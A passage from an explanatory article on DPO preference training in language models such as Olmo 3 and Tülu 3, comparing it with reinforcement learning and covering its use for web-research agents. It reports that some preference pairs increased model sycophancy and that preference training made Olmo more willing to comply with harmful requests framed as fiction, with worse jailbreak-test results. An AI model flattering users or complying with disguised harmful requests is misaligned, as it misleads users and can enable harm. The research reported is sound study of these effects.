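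Blank and colleagues also trained on the Olmo 3 pairs with six other objectives, including IPO, KTO and SimPO, and all six produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. For this behaviour, the choice of pairs mattered far more than the choice of objective. The official Tülu 3 model, whose pairs came from a varied pool, had become slightly less sycophantic during DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced the responses in those pairs with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate of sycophancy more than doubled.

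A judge can also pass on its tastes. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports that DPO moved Tülu 3's brand choices 8 points towards those of GPT-4o, its only judge, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14 points. Olmo 3's tastes also changed. When asked to choose a sauce, the 7B model picked pesto 27% of the time before DPO and 67% after. A search of its 260,000 preference pairs for advice on the products studied found the model's preferred brand in only three chosen answers and one rejected answer.

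Ai2 (2026) reports that Goodfire, an interpretability company, found that preference training made Olmo more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as dangerous instructions framed as fiction. Part of the cause was a set of pairs in which the chosen response complied and the rejected one didn't. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) also found such pairs in the dataset, and worse results on jailbreak tests after DPO. However, Ai2's own average safety score for the 7B Instruct model rose only from 89.5 to 89.9 at this stage. Outsiders could trace the problem to the data because Ai2 publishes every pair.

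### The preference stage beside reinforcement learning

Ai2 tested whether Olmo 3 needed both DPO and reinforcement learning. These are averages over ten benchmarks for the 7B Think model, with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning where it applies:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 70.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 72.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

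The two gains are nearly additive, so the stages seem to do different things. DPO helped more with coding, while reinforcement learning helped more with following precise instructions, which DPO made slightly worse. Each result comes from a single evaluation run, but the larger differences on individual benchmarks are well beyond the usual noise.

More reinforcement learning can also erase some of DPO's gains. DPO raised the 32B Think model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 69.1% to 78.6%. After the extended reinforcement learning run for version 3.1, the win rate was back at 69.1%, although scores on competition mathematics had kept improving.

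Not all of the other recipes include a preference stage. The table lists the main stages after pretraining, based mostly on summaries from Lambert and Interconnects.

| Model | Year | Main stages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2024 | Six rounds of fine-tuning and DPO |
| Tülu 3 | 2024 | Fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, twice |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | Fine-tuning, preference training on reasoning |
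| LFM2 | 2025 | Length-normalised DPO, then reinforcement learning |
| Olmo 3 | 2025 | Fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | Fine-tuning, three stages of reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek V4 | 2026 | More than ten specialist models, distilled into one |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2026 | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, two rounds of distillation |

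In newer distillation recipes, developers first train specialist models in areas such as mathematics or coding. A general model then writes its own responses and learns to match the relevant specialist's probabilities token by token. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models from December 2025 still had a preference stage, which combined DPO with a second offline objective on data scored by a reward model. A summary may omit a minor stage, so a developer may have used DPO even if the summary doesn't mention it.

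Timbers, who worked on Olmo 3, says that DPO began to disappear from the leading recipes after DeepSeek-R1. Preferences now mostly enter as rewards during reinforcement learning. Lambert's explanation is that Olmo learns from the outputs of many other models, which leaves flaws for DPO to correct, while a laboratory that generates more of its own data has less to fix. Lambert calls DPO "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model". Both are giving informed opinions without experiments to support them. Timbers also suspects that fashion plays a part, because the Nemotron 3 Super report found large gains from a traditional RLHF stage after most others had dropped it.

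Image generation developers have settled on a different approach, DPO combined with GRPO, according to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), which reviewed ten technical reports from April 2025 to April 2026. GRPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm that needs no value network.

### Preference pairs for agents

DPO can also train agents, whose "responses" are long series of searches, tool calls and reasoning steps. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model trained with two DPO stages and no separate fine-tuning stage, because fine-tuning quickly damaged its general abilities. The first DPO stage covers a broad mixture of tasks, the second uses synthetic pairs for research agents, and reinforcement learning follows.

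In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used no reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 examples of web research, then had it attempt each task several times. A stronger model scored the attempts, and they paired the best two with the worst two, which gave about 21,000 on-policy pairs.

DPO improved the fine-tuned model on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The largest gain was on the text questions in GAIA, a test for general assistants, where the score rose from 47.6% to 51.5%. There were only 103 questions, so this gain amounts to four more correct answers. The consistent improvement across benchmarks is better evidence that DPO helped than any single gain. The 4B and 14B versions also improved on both benchmarks reported for them.

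Zhou and colleagues avoided online training mainly because of its cost. In a trial, 50 steps of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They put the extra search cost of their method at zero, but this doesn't count the searches needed to collect the data. At four pairs per task, 21,000 pairs require at least 21,000 attempts. With 11 searches per attempt, at their price of $1 per 1,000 searches, that would cost about $230, but others can reuse the pairs.

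OffSeeker's results don't show that DPO can replace reinforcement learning for agents. On BrowseComp-ZH, a set of difficult Chinese web searches, DPO raised the agent's score from 24.2% to 26.6%. WebExplorer, an agent of the same size trained with reinforcement learning, reached 31.8%, though OffSeeker did better on three of the other benchmarks. The larger WebSailor-V2 went from 28.3% after fine-tuning to 44.1% after reinforcement learning. These agents also differ in their training data, so a fair comparison would start both methods from the same fine-tuned model, with the same search budget.
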